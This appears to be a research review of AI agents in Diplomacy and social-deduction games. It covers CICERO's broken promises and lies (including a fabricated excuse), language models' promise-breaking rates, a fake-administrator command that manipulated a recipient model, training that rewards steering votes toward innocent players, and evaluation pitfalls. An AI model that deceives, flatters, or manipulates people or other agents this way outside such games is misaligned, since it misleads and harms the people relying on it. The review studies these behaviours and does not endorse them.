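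Jonathan May, Wongkamjan's co-author, was blunter about CICERO's conversation. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he called it "garbage" that repeated what earlier players had said and did not reflect what CICERO was doing. The measurements don't support the last claim. CICERO's messages usually fitted its plan in Meta's tests, and May's study with Wongkamjan found that CICERO seldom broke a stated commitment.

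### Did CICERO keep its word?

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* says that CICERO was made "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the Meta team, posted that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, likewise explained in December 2022 that CICERO might not follow through on a plan it had discussed, but did not deliberately lie to mislead an opponent.

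CICERO recalculated its plan after every message, so its plan could change after it made a promise. Suppose CICERO is playing France. Early in the turn, its best plan is to support an English fleet, and it sends England a sincere promise to do so. Two minutes later, Germany offers to help France capture an English supply center. Attacking England now looks better, and the earlier promise carries too little weight to prevent the attack. Nothing in the system requires CICERO to warn England. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* adds that CICERO could mislead players by leaving out information, even when its messages conveyed its actual intent.

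Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, rejected Meta's description altogether. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. This definition concerns patterns of behavior, so it can apply even to a program without beliefs or goals of its own. In the transcripts Meta had released, they found several cases they considered deceptive.

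In the most serious case, CICERO, playing France, first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Finally, it told Germany that England believed this and that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO cannot have just changed its mind about helping England, because it made the promise after planning the betrayal.

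The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* considers how Meta might defend even this sequence. CICERO's plan could have switched to supporting England just before the promise and back afterward, so that each message matched the plan at the time. The essay concedes that this is technically possible but dismisses it as an absurd way to think about deception, because no one can rely on intentions that flip every few seconds.

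The promise to England may instead have been a mistake by CICERO's language model. CICERO's filters did not catch every message that contradicted its plan. The filter that checked strategy also had no penalty for misleading anyone, so it would have been more likely to pass a reassuring message than one that put England on guard. The transcript alone can't show whether CICERO changed its plan or its language model made a mistake. Either way, CICERO told Germany about England's false belief and left England to act on it, which a sincere change of mind does not excuse.

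Replanning better explains two other cases. In one, CICERO agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In the other, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Both agreements may have matched CICERO's plans when it made them. Both cases would still count as deception under Wongkamjan and colleagues' broad definition.

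When the Russian player asked CICERO why it had attacked, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. This answer is poor evidence of why it attacked. The planner gave the language model a list of moves without the reasons for them, so the model had to write an explanation like one a human player might give.

In the last case, CICERO went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Replanning cannot excuse this lie, because there was no plan to revise. The planner cannot have chosen the lie as a strategy, because it handled only moves. The language model was imitating what people say when they have been away. Meta's method of keeping CICERO honest applied only to what it said about its orders, so it did not prevent false statements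 about anything else.

Part of the dispute is about what honesty requires. Park and colleagues say that a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that this would make every change of plan dishonest, even with fair warning. The objection seems right, but it does not help CICERO much because, as the essay notes, CICERO did not give such warnings.

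### How often did CICERO break commitments?

The transcripts show that CICERO could mislead people, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan and colleagues provide a rough count from their 24 games. Their program flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people (53 of 6,960) and 1.5% of people's messages to one another (35 of 2,276).

However, the program made many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages by hand and found 28 that they considered deceptive. The program caught 20 of these but also flagged 19 other messages, so only about half of the messages it flagged were ones the experts considered deceptive (a precision of 0.51). In one game, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if Turkey forced it out of Serbia, and the program misread this as a promise to move to Serbia.

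These errors don't necessarily favor CICERO. In the hand-checked sample, the program wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the innocent messages. If the same rate applied to every sender, about half of CICERO's flagged messages to people would be false alarms, compared with about a quarter of those between people. The true difference would then be larger than the raw difference. But CICERO sent far more messages than people did. Counting messages to all recipients, each CICERO averaged 1.3 flagged messages and each person averaged 1.4.

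The program also missed deception that did not involve a specific move. In one game, a human playing Italy told CICERO, which was playing Turkey, that they would gladly work with it against Austria. This was deceptive, but the player had not promised any particular order. People often lied about alliances in this way, so the count probably misses much of their deception. It would also miss any empty offer of friendship from CICERO.

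People nevertheless marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable. People labeled 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients spotted only five. The recipients also marked 157 messages as lies that the senders had not. CICERO's higher figure may therefore reflect its odd wording, its changes of plan or the players' distrust of bots.

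People also lied to CICERO more than to each other. They labeled 5.3% of their messages to CICERO (273 messages) as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. The researchers suggest that players expected CICERO not to hold a grudge. In 2022, The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* had argued that people could beat CICERO once they knew that it always played honestly. The players in these games knew that they faced CICERO, and it still won most of the time despite their lies.

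### Playing without a planning engine

General-purpose language models can now play the whole game without a planner like CICERO's. In June 2025, Every's *AI Diplomacy* presented a series of games among 18 such models. Each player could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. The organizers reported that OpenAI's o3 schemed against other models, while Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to winning. They based these impressions on watching the games and did not systematically count lies.

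*Democratizing Diplomacy* is a more controlled test. Its software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and prompts the model for messages and orders. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended no later than the game year 1925. The score combined how long a model survived, how many supply centers it held and, if it won, how early. The highest average scores were 41.2 for o3 and 40.6 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2. The lowest was 29.4, for the small model Gemma 3 12B.

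These scores show that the models could play, but not that they played as well as CICERO, since they faced neither CICERO nor people. Their tactics also had basic flaws. The game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid, a problem CICERO's planner was meant to prevent. Smaller models also tended to leave their units in place. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand aggressive play, Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. After the same change, Devstral-Small, playing France, won 9 of 10 games, up from 3 of 10. Ten games is a small sample, but the new instructions dealt mainly with orders and had a large effect, which fits the view that tactics drive results.

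The researchers also compared o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without negotiation. With negotiation, o3 scored only 0.65 more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without it, o3 led by 3.1. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it less likely to take their territory. If so, talk can hold a strong player back, but the evidence is weak because the 0.65 estimate is so uncertain that the true gap with negotiation could also be about 3.

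Many of the models' promises came to nothing. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out promises in eight games for each of four models, and then to judge whether the next orders fulfilled them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The rate depended heavily on the type of promise:

| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To join an attack | To support a unit |
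|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* calls these "betrayal rates" and suggests that the models keep the promises they lose least by keeping. Incompetence could explain part of the pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order. The models often got support orders wrong, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, whatever the reason. The rates cannot be compared with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises.

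In another experiment, every other country treated Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient it had to obey worked about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations more than twice as much. The only recipient model tested was Mistral-Small, and a person would probably have dismissed the command. Persuasion between language models can therefore depend on weaknesses that people don't share.

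### What kind of talk goes with success?

Human players who negotiate more tend to do better. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, giving personal thoughts, paying compliments and offering reassurance. The study then compared each player's use of these tactics in a game year with the number of supply centers the player gained or lost that year.

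All eight tactics correlated with gains. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), and weakest for personal thoughts (0.13). Even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in players' gains. Models that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centers were right about 61% of the time, against 50% for a simple baseline. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers did, even among players with the same number of centers.

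None of this proves that the talk caused the success. Skilled players may both talk more and move better, and a player who is doing well may attract more conversation. Apologies, for example, had a correlation of 0.18 with gains, but taking someone's supply center is both a gain and a reason to apologize. Discussing moves was most closely tied to success, but it is also hard to separate from tactical skill, because a player needs a good plan to have much worth discussing.

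Li and colleagues also had three language models write replies in 1,000 situations from human games. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centers made the models' style more like people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The researchers did not have the retrained models play Diplomacy, so they could not tell whether the more humanlike messages would win more games.

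## How do language-model agents work out who has a hidden role?

In Diplomacy, CICERO only had to predict what the other players would do. An agent in Werewolf or Avalon also has to work out who is on which side. Some researchers prompt a language model to write down its suspicions before it speaks or votes. Others have a separate program calculate how likely each player is to be evil. A third group trains the model by rewarding correct guesses.

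### What a good guess looks like

Anyone can calculate the answer these agents should reach in a short game of Avalon. In the five-player puzzle from Rahimirad and colleagues, two failed quests cleared Eve and left each of the others with a 50% chance of being evil. If we call the other four A to D, with A and B on the first failed team and C and D on the second, the evil pair must be A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D, each with a 25% probability.

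Rahimirad and colleagues quote a language model's wrong answer, which assigns everyone, including E, a 50% chance because each player supposedly appears in half of the possible pairs. That is wrong even before the first quest, because each of the five players appears in only four of the ten possible pairs.

Now suppose that A and C go on a third quest and it succeeds. The puzzle assumes that an evil player on a team sabotages it with a probability of 0.7, so an evil player holds back with a probability of 0.3. The four pairs no longer explain the results equally well:

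| Evil pair | Chance that A and C's quest succeeds | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 5% |
| A and D | 0.3 | 18% |
| B and C | 0.3 | 18% |
| B and D | 1 | 59% |

The last column divides each chance by their total, 1.69. Adding up the pairs that include a given player gives A and C each a 23% chance of being evil, while B and D rise to 77%.

The rules of the game were enough to clear E, but the update after the third quest also depends on an assumption about how often evil players sabotage. If they always did, the third quest would prove that B and D were the evil pair. If they sabotaged only 30% of the time, to avoid suspicion, A and C would each still have a 41% chance of being evil.

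The players know more than an observer. If A is good, A knew B was evil as soon as their quest failed. But A still had to persuade the others, and B could make the same accusation against A.

### Prompting a model to write down its suspicions

The earliest language-model agents for Werewolf relied on prompts alone, with no change to the model's parameters. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), a program retrieved relevant messages and lessons from past games before each turn and prompted the model to reflect on them. Such agents could hold a conversation, but *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2024) found systematic biases in their choices. That paper's agent used the language model to propose several actions and a separately trained policy to choose among them.

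*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* introduced ReCon (recursive contemplation), in which the model reasons in two passes before it speaks. In the first pass, it forms first-order beliefs about who is evil and drafts a message. In the second, it forms second-order beliefs about what the other players would conclude from the draft, then revises it. For example, Merlin might draft "Dave is evil, leave him out". On the second pass, the model should realize that the evil players would wonder how Merlin knew, and it might instead point out that Dave's last quest failed.

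Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted this method in *AVCORP* for a player trying to identify the evil team. In the second pass, the model must also check that its main claims are based on a quest result, a vote or a quoted statement, and that it has not changed its mind since the last round without new evidence.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, measured how much such instructions help. They had small open models play the good side in Werewolf with four different prompts. One added nothing, one asked for explicit beliefs about hidden roles, one asked for the effect that the player wanted to have on others, and one asked for both. The good side won this share of games:

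| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Intended effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Writing down beliefs helped every model, though some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. When Qwen3-4B planned how to influence others without stating any beliefs, its win rate fell by nearly half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better persuasion can spread a mistaken suspicion. Even when told to do both, every model lost most of its games.

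An agent that relies on prompts must also keep track of the facts in a growing transcript, and it often gets them wrong. Rahimirad and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to flag messages that contradicted the game record or made up events. In Avalon games, it flagged 20% of the good agents' messages when the agents used the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and 33% when they used the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4.1's labels matched human labels on 95 of 100 test messages.

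Language models can also be too agreeable to play this game well. In the same study, agents on the good side did worse when they ran on the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 than on the 70-billion-parameter version. In the chat logs, the larger model gave in to requests from evil players, such as "I should be in the party."

### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, an Avalon agent in which a language model reads the chat and writes messages, while a separate program tracks who is probably evil and decides how to vote. GRAIL plays only on the good side, in a six-player game with two evil players and no special roles.

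GRAIL stores its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities to the evidence and rules that constrain them. The unknowns are the players' sides, and one rule requires exactly two evil players. A small neural network also estimates the chance that each player is evil from the teams, votes and quest results so far. It learned how evil players tend to act from more than 100,000 recorded games, without any of their chat, whereas the worked example assumed a sabotage rate of 0.7. Tests with smaller samples suggested that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough.

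The graph then combines these estimates. For each player, it compares the most plausible assignment of roles in which that player is evil with the most plausible one in which they are good. The roles constrain one another, so if two players are almost certainly evil, the rest are almost certainly good, however oddly they have voted. The calculation is approximate because the graph contains loops.

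The language model contributes through a simple question. Given the chat and the current beliefs, should each player's probability of being evil go up, go down or stay the same? GRAIL turns the answer into a prior, the probability it starts from before it weighs the votes and quests:

prior = 0.5 + β for "up", 0.5 − β for "down", and 0.5 for "same"

The researchers asked for a direction instead of a number because language models often handle numbers badly. The number β (beta) sets how much the talk counts. The researchers kept β near zero early in the game, when players have little information, and raised it later.

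In the worked example, A had a 23% chance of being evil after the third quest. If the language model found A's messages suspicious, that chance would rise to 31% with β at 0.1, and to 47% with β at 0.25, the highest value the researchers tested. Even at 47%, A would still look more likely good than evil.

Smaller models needed a smaller β because they interpreted the chat less accurately. When used alone to identify evil players, Llama 3.1's "up" answers had an F-score of 0.73 for the 405-billion-parameter version but only 0.47 for the 8-billion one. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76 with the small model but barely changed it with the large one.

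A fixed rule then decides GRAIL's actions. In the first round, GRAIL approves any team. After that, it approves a team only if it considers every member more likely to be good than evil. As leader, it picks the players it considers most likely to be good. Finally, the language model receives the updated beliefs and writes a message to support the choice.

### How well GRAIL plays against other agents

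The researchers tested GRAIL in games with four copies of one agent on the good side and two copies of another on the evil side. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1 as their language model. Each percentage below is the good side's win rate over 20 games:

| Good team | Evil: ReCon | Evil: DeepSeek-R1 | Evil: o4-mini | Evil: random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
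| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Random moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRAIL won 75% of its 80 games and DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, a difference of three games that could easily be chance. GRAIL had a clearer advantage in efficiency, generating about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. It also depended less on model size. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it won more often than a reasoning agent using the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

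Correct beliefs did not help much when only one player held them. Against ReCon and o4-mini, a good team of four ReCon agents won 20% of games on average. Replacing one of them with GRAIL raised this to 23%, and replacing two raised it to 43%. A proposed team needs a majority of the six votes, so one well-informed player has to persuade others. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively. In a separate experiment, it nevertheless won most of its games against human evil players.

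### Rules for weighing claims

In *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates the game log into a list of constraints, and a solver goes through every possible assignment of roles. Unlike GRAIL, this method does not need records of past games for training.

Some constraints are hard. If two sabotage cards turn up on a quest, at least two members of the team are evil, and the solver discards every assignment that doesn't fit. What players say only changes the scores of the assignments that remain:

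score = (product of the weights of the claims that fit) × (1 + sum of the weights of the suspicions that fit)

A firm claim, such as "I am Percival", multiplies the score by a large number, while a weak suspicion or a vote against a team adds only a little. The solver can set these smaller weights by how much each suspicion would reduce uncertainty about the roles. It then divides each score by the total to get a probability.

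Xu and colleagues tested the method on records of six-player human Avalon games in which no good player lied about their role. The task was to name every player's exact role from the viewpoint of an ordinary good player. The solver's most likely assignment was right for 53% of players when it used only the hard constraints, and for 65% when it also used the claims and suspicions. A language model that read the same history got 21% right, less than the 33% expected from random guessing. It did no better when shown the solver's answer, scoring 15% to 20%.

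A score below chance suggests that the model was failing at something basic, such as counting the roles, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a stronger model would judge other players. The solver gives firm claims heavy weight regardless of who makes them, even though evil players have good reason to make false ones. It also needs informative public events. In records of Mafia games, where the only public events besides the talk are deaths and votes, its player-by-player accuracy for an innocent player was 74%, compared with 69% for guessing.

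### When the agent can ignore the probabilities

GRAIL's votes always follow its calculated beliefs. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the probabilities in the prompt and lets the language model decide what to do with them. The Werewolf games in the study had nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch who can poison someone, and a hunter who can shoot someone on dying.

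A program kept a table of role probabilities for each player and updated it after each claim, vote or death. The size of an update depended on the type of event, the role it pointed to, and how credible the source seemed. An accusation by a trusted player changed the probabilities more than the same accusation by a suspect. The researchers set the weights for these factors by hand.

Across 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the good side won 20.5% of games without the table and 39.0% with it. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it is hard to explain. Agents acted against the table's top suspect only about 21% of the time. The good side won 25.3% of games when only its own players had the table and 31.3% when only the werewolves had it, even though the table should have helped the werewolves.

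The table may have worked indirectly, for example by making agents more cautious. Witches used their poison in 11 games with the table and 29 without it, and they killed someone on their own side 4 times with it and 22 times without it. Gao and colleagues do not establish the cause.

Telling agents more firmly to follow the table did not help. They acted on its top suspect 28% of the time, up from 25%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference that could easily be chance with 80 games per version. The table often rated several players almost equally suspicious. When only good players had it, its top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random pick from the other eight players.

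### How much does the talk reveal?

To test how much GRAIL relied on conversation, Rahimirad and colleagues set β to zero, so that the language model still wrote messages but its reading of the chat no longer affected GRAIL's beliefs. This version won 75% of 40 games with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests that much of the information came from votes and quest results. A version that relied only on the language model's reading of the chat did far worse with small models than with large ones.

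The full GRAIL system beat both partial versions, so the chat did help, mainly by letting GRAIL reach the right answer sooner. GRAIL's beliefs were confident and accurate by the third round with the chat, but not until the fourth or fifth without it.

The quests in these games may have been unusually informative because the evil agents were told to sabotage them unless they had a compelling reason not to. In the worked example, this pushes the sabotage rate toward 1, where a few quests can be enough to show who is evil. If evil players held off on sabotage, the others would have to rely more on conversation to identify them.

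Saad and colleagues found almost the opposite in their collection of 250 five-player Avalon games. One good player, the investigator, has to name the two evil players among the other four, so a random guess is right 16.7% of the time. Quest results alone identified the pair in only 12 games. A random choice among the pairs still possible after the quests would be right in about 81 games, or 32%. GPT-5.4 used both the discussion and the game record to write the analyses in the collection, and these named the right pair in 233 games.

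That last figure overstates what a model can work out from the talk. GPT-5.4 wrote two analyses for each round, and a second model chose which to keep. In the 79% of cases where the two analyses were equally sound, the second model could see the true roles and favored the analysis closer to them. Current models did less well without this help. In 25 of the games, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, naming the right pair 18 times, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro managed it 12 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 16 times. These results are still well above what the quests alone would allow.

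But no human spoke in these games. The researchers fixed the quest results in advance and had language models write nearly all the dialogue, giving each speaker a tactic to follow. Some tactics, such as cherry-picking evidence, were available only to evil players, so the dialogue may reveal more about roles than human conversation would. GRAIL's games and this collection also differ in how much information about roles their designers put into the actions and how much into the dialogue, so we can't tell from either how much people reveal by talking.

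### Rewarding wins

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the language model itself. The model produces several responses or plays several games, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Zhang and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attempt with others from a similar situation:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

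Suppose a model plays four games, wins one, and receives a reward of 1 for the win and 0 for each loss. The win has an advantage of about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training makes everything the model wrote in the winning game more likely, including its mistakes, and everything it wrote in the other three less likely, even if it correctly identified a werewolf and the other players ignored it. If the model loses all four games, it learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the average.

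Zhang and colleagues first tried this win-or-lose reward in six games, training one player while the others stayed fixed. The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. Results were best in Secret Hitler, a hidden-team game with elections and policies, where the average reward ended at about 0.63.

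One Avalon role, the Assassin, did improve steadily when the researchers trained a model on that role alone. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying Merlin, so the reward for winning depends heavily on a single correct inference. The trained Assassin also wrote less, often just agreeing with the others during the discussion and focusing on the final guess.

### Rewarding correct guesses

The researchers then rewarded models directly for inferring hidden roles from a partial transcript. Accuracy rose in every completed run:

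| Model | Avalon: which side each player is on | Werewolf: who the werewolves are |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 78% | 46% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% → 71% | 47% → 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% → 70% | 33% → 44% |
| GLM-4-9B | 58% → 69% | 29% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-7B | run not complete | 29% → 38% |

These figures compare scores from early and late in training, not scores on a separate set of games. In Avalon with two evil players, calling everyone good would be right for 60% of players in a five-player game and 67% in a six-player game. Against that baseline, most of the models began with little or no skill, and three of the four ended only slightly above 67%.

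Training seems to have taught Qwen2.5-7B to use a long game record that had previously made its guesses worse. Early in training, its accuracy at Avalon fell as evidence accumulated, from 58% at the first mission to 48% at the second and 41% at the third. Late in training, it scored 71%, 85% and 80%. In Werewolf, its F-score for naming the werewolves fell from 0.42 on the first day to 0.34 on the third before training, but rose from 0.53 to 0.75 after it.

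Zhang and colleagues also rewarded models for influencing other players. In one task, the model played a human ally of the werewolf in One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf. It earned a reward when the other players voted for an innocent player of its choice. Success improved for all five models, by between 2% (Qwen3-4B) and 29% (DeepSeek-7B). In an Avalon task, the other agents voted on a team before and after reading the model's message. The gains were more even, from 11% to 21%.

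Sarkar and colleagues had made a similar division in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a game based on Among Us, in which an impostor hides among a crew. They trained models to listen by having them predict the impostor from the discussion, and to speak by rewarding messages that moved other crew members' beliefs toward the real impostor. This roughly doubled the win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning. The vote-steering task, by contrast, rewarded getting an innocent player accused.

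### Training a whole team

Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the rewards for inference and influence in full games, with one model playing everyone on a side. The trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The trained model also played 100 nine-player games against werewolves run by each of nine other models, and won 72% to 96% of them, depending on the opponent.

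The researchers rewarded events close to winning, such as voting out a werewolf, but did not use winning itself as the main reward in these runs. The success therefore suggests that frequent, specific feedback works better than a single score at the end. It does not show that the gains came mainly from better inference, because the trained side's F-score for identifying roles against the other models was only 0.52 to 0.64, far less impressive than its win rate.

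The good players were also all copies of the same model. They may have learned to coordinate in ways only copies would understand, as DORA did in Diplomacy, or to suspect anyone who didn't write like them. Changing the werewolves' model does not rule this out, because a different model might stand out even more. A better test would put one trained agent among unfamiliar teammates, as Rahimirad and colleagues did with GRAIL.

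### What the reward leaves out

Rewarding a model for correct guesses can teach it to name too many suspects. Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of their Avalon games, first to imitate the written analyses and then with reinforcement learning. Their original rewards included the F-score of the model's list of suspects. Naming three players, including both evil ones, scores 0.8, while naming two and getting one wrong scores 0.5. The model learned to name about three of the four candidates. During the reinforcement stage, its average F-score at the end of a game rose from 0.70 to 0.78, but the share of games in which it named exactly the right pair fell from 36% to 33%.

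The researchers then replaced two rewards that the model could earn without finding the evil players. The new rewards depended on whether the model put each player on the right side and suspected the evil players more than the good ones. The share of exact answers rose to 64%. A version that also learned to label each speaker's tactic reached 72%, or 18 of 25 games, the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

This improvement carried over only partly to records of 20 games between people. The best version's F-score across all rounds was 0.58, up from 0.43 for the untrained model with the same prompt. By the end of the game, it named exactly the right pair 35% of the time, compared with 20% before training and 10% for random guessing. But the untrained model reached 40% with a different prompt.

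## Do correct guesses show an understanding of other players' minds?

Some of the agents described so far can identify the hidden players well above chance, but this doesn't prove that they understand the other players. A model that has learned that werewolves tend to hesitate can vote against whoever hesitates most and often be right, without considering what anyone wants or believes. A player who did think about the others' goals would often cast the same vote.

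*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) calls this the cue-sufficiency problem. It arises because these games usually have two sides, and suspicious behavior points to only one of them. A better test would use situations where the visible cues suggest one action and the other players' goals call for another. An agent that models minds should play differently when another player's goals change, even if that player's behavior looks the same. It should also act on its predictions, which language models do not always do.

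### What a rank shows

Leaderboards seldom include such situations. Kelly reported that on 22 January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the Werewolf leaderboard of Kaggle's Game Arena, a public site where AI models compete. By 2 April, GPT-5.4 led with a rating of 0.00078, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.003776, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Newer models have come out since.

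The leaderboard uses an "equilibrium rating" because Elo ratings, familiar from chess, depend on which opponents a player happens to face. Suppose model A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If someone enters five near-copies of B, A's Elo rating rises and C's falls, although no model is playing better or worse. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* proposes treating the evaluation as a game and rating models at its equilibrium, so that redundant entries don't distort the result. The rating roughly measures how well a model would do against the mix of opponents at that equilibrium. The best models score close to zero because none can gain much against the others.

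GPT-5.4's lead was less than 0.005, and Doroshenko gives no margin of error, so the lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 was the better player. Rankings also go out of date quickly. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that keeps re-testing models and plays most of its games between models whose relative ranking is still uncertain.

Even a precise and current rank would not show what the best models are good at. The essay *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* argues that ideal play in Mafia is close to killing at random, apart from the special roles. If discussion helped the innocent players, the mafia could stop scheming and imitate them perfectly, and if it helped the mafia, the innocent players could ignore it and choose victims at random. On this argument, a high rank mostly shows that a model exploits other players' mistakes.

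Those mistakes can be very basic. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organizers and participants of a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, analyzes 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played a six-player version of Mafia, the word game Codenames, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, and Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. The competition rated agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is.

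In the final stage, the top Mafia agent in the division for small models made an error, such as an invalid move, in 4 of its 130 games. At least one of its opponents made an error in 129 of the 130, and 61 games ended early because of an opponent's error. Mafia games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, so agents had little time to infer anyone's intentions. The organizers concluded that the Mafia ranking mostly reflected which agents survived other agents' failures.

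The rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma were easier to interpret. The top three Colonel Blotto agents caused no errors in 446 games, and the prisoner's dilemma software replaced invalid moves with cooperation. As a rule of thumb for other competitions, the organizers suggest that a rank is weak evidence of strategic skill if more than about 30% of games contain errors and failed games typically end before the halfway point. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* takes a more formal approach for two-player games, separately estimating how reliably a model avoids such failures and how well it plays when it avoids them.

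An overall Mafia rank also mixes two skills, playing as mafia and playing as a villager. Agents in the competition won more often as mafia. One team's improvements raised its villager win rate from 16% to 60%, while its mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%.

### Three other explanations of a good score

Even if every player follows the rules, a good score has at least three possible explanations that don't involve modeling minds:

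| Explanation | Source of the right answers | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | One answer is right most of the time | Score each type of answer separately |
| Voting records | Votes and other public actions reveal the roles | Remove the conversation and see whether the score falls |
| Memorized strategy | A fixed rule happens to suit the game | Change the players' goals, or the game, so that the rule fails |

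### Base rates

A study of lying in Avalon shows that a base rate can be very misleading. In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash label 2,384 messages from 20 games between people as true or deceptive. The model was right 37.8% of the time when it was given only the message, and 69.5% of the time when it was also given everything the players had said earlier in the game.

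Because 82% of the messages were truthful, a program that always answered "true" would have been right 82% of the time. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the researchers trained for the task, did this. Gemini's improvement when given the history therefore may not mean that it got better at recognizing lies.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the scores on truthful and deceptive messages, so a program that always gives the same answer gets 50%. By this measure, Gemini improved only from 52.0% to 52.5%. The two measures together reveal what changed. If *t* is the share of truthful messages that Gemini labeled correctly and *d* is the share of deceptive ones, then

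accuracy = 0.82*t* + 0.18*d*

balanced accuracy = (*t* + *d*) / 2

Solving these equations gives approximately:

| What Gemini saw | Truthful messages labeled correctly | Deceptive messages labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 30% | 74% |
| The message and the earlier dialogue | 79% | 26% |

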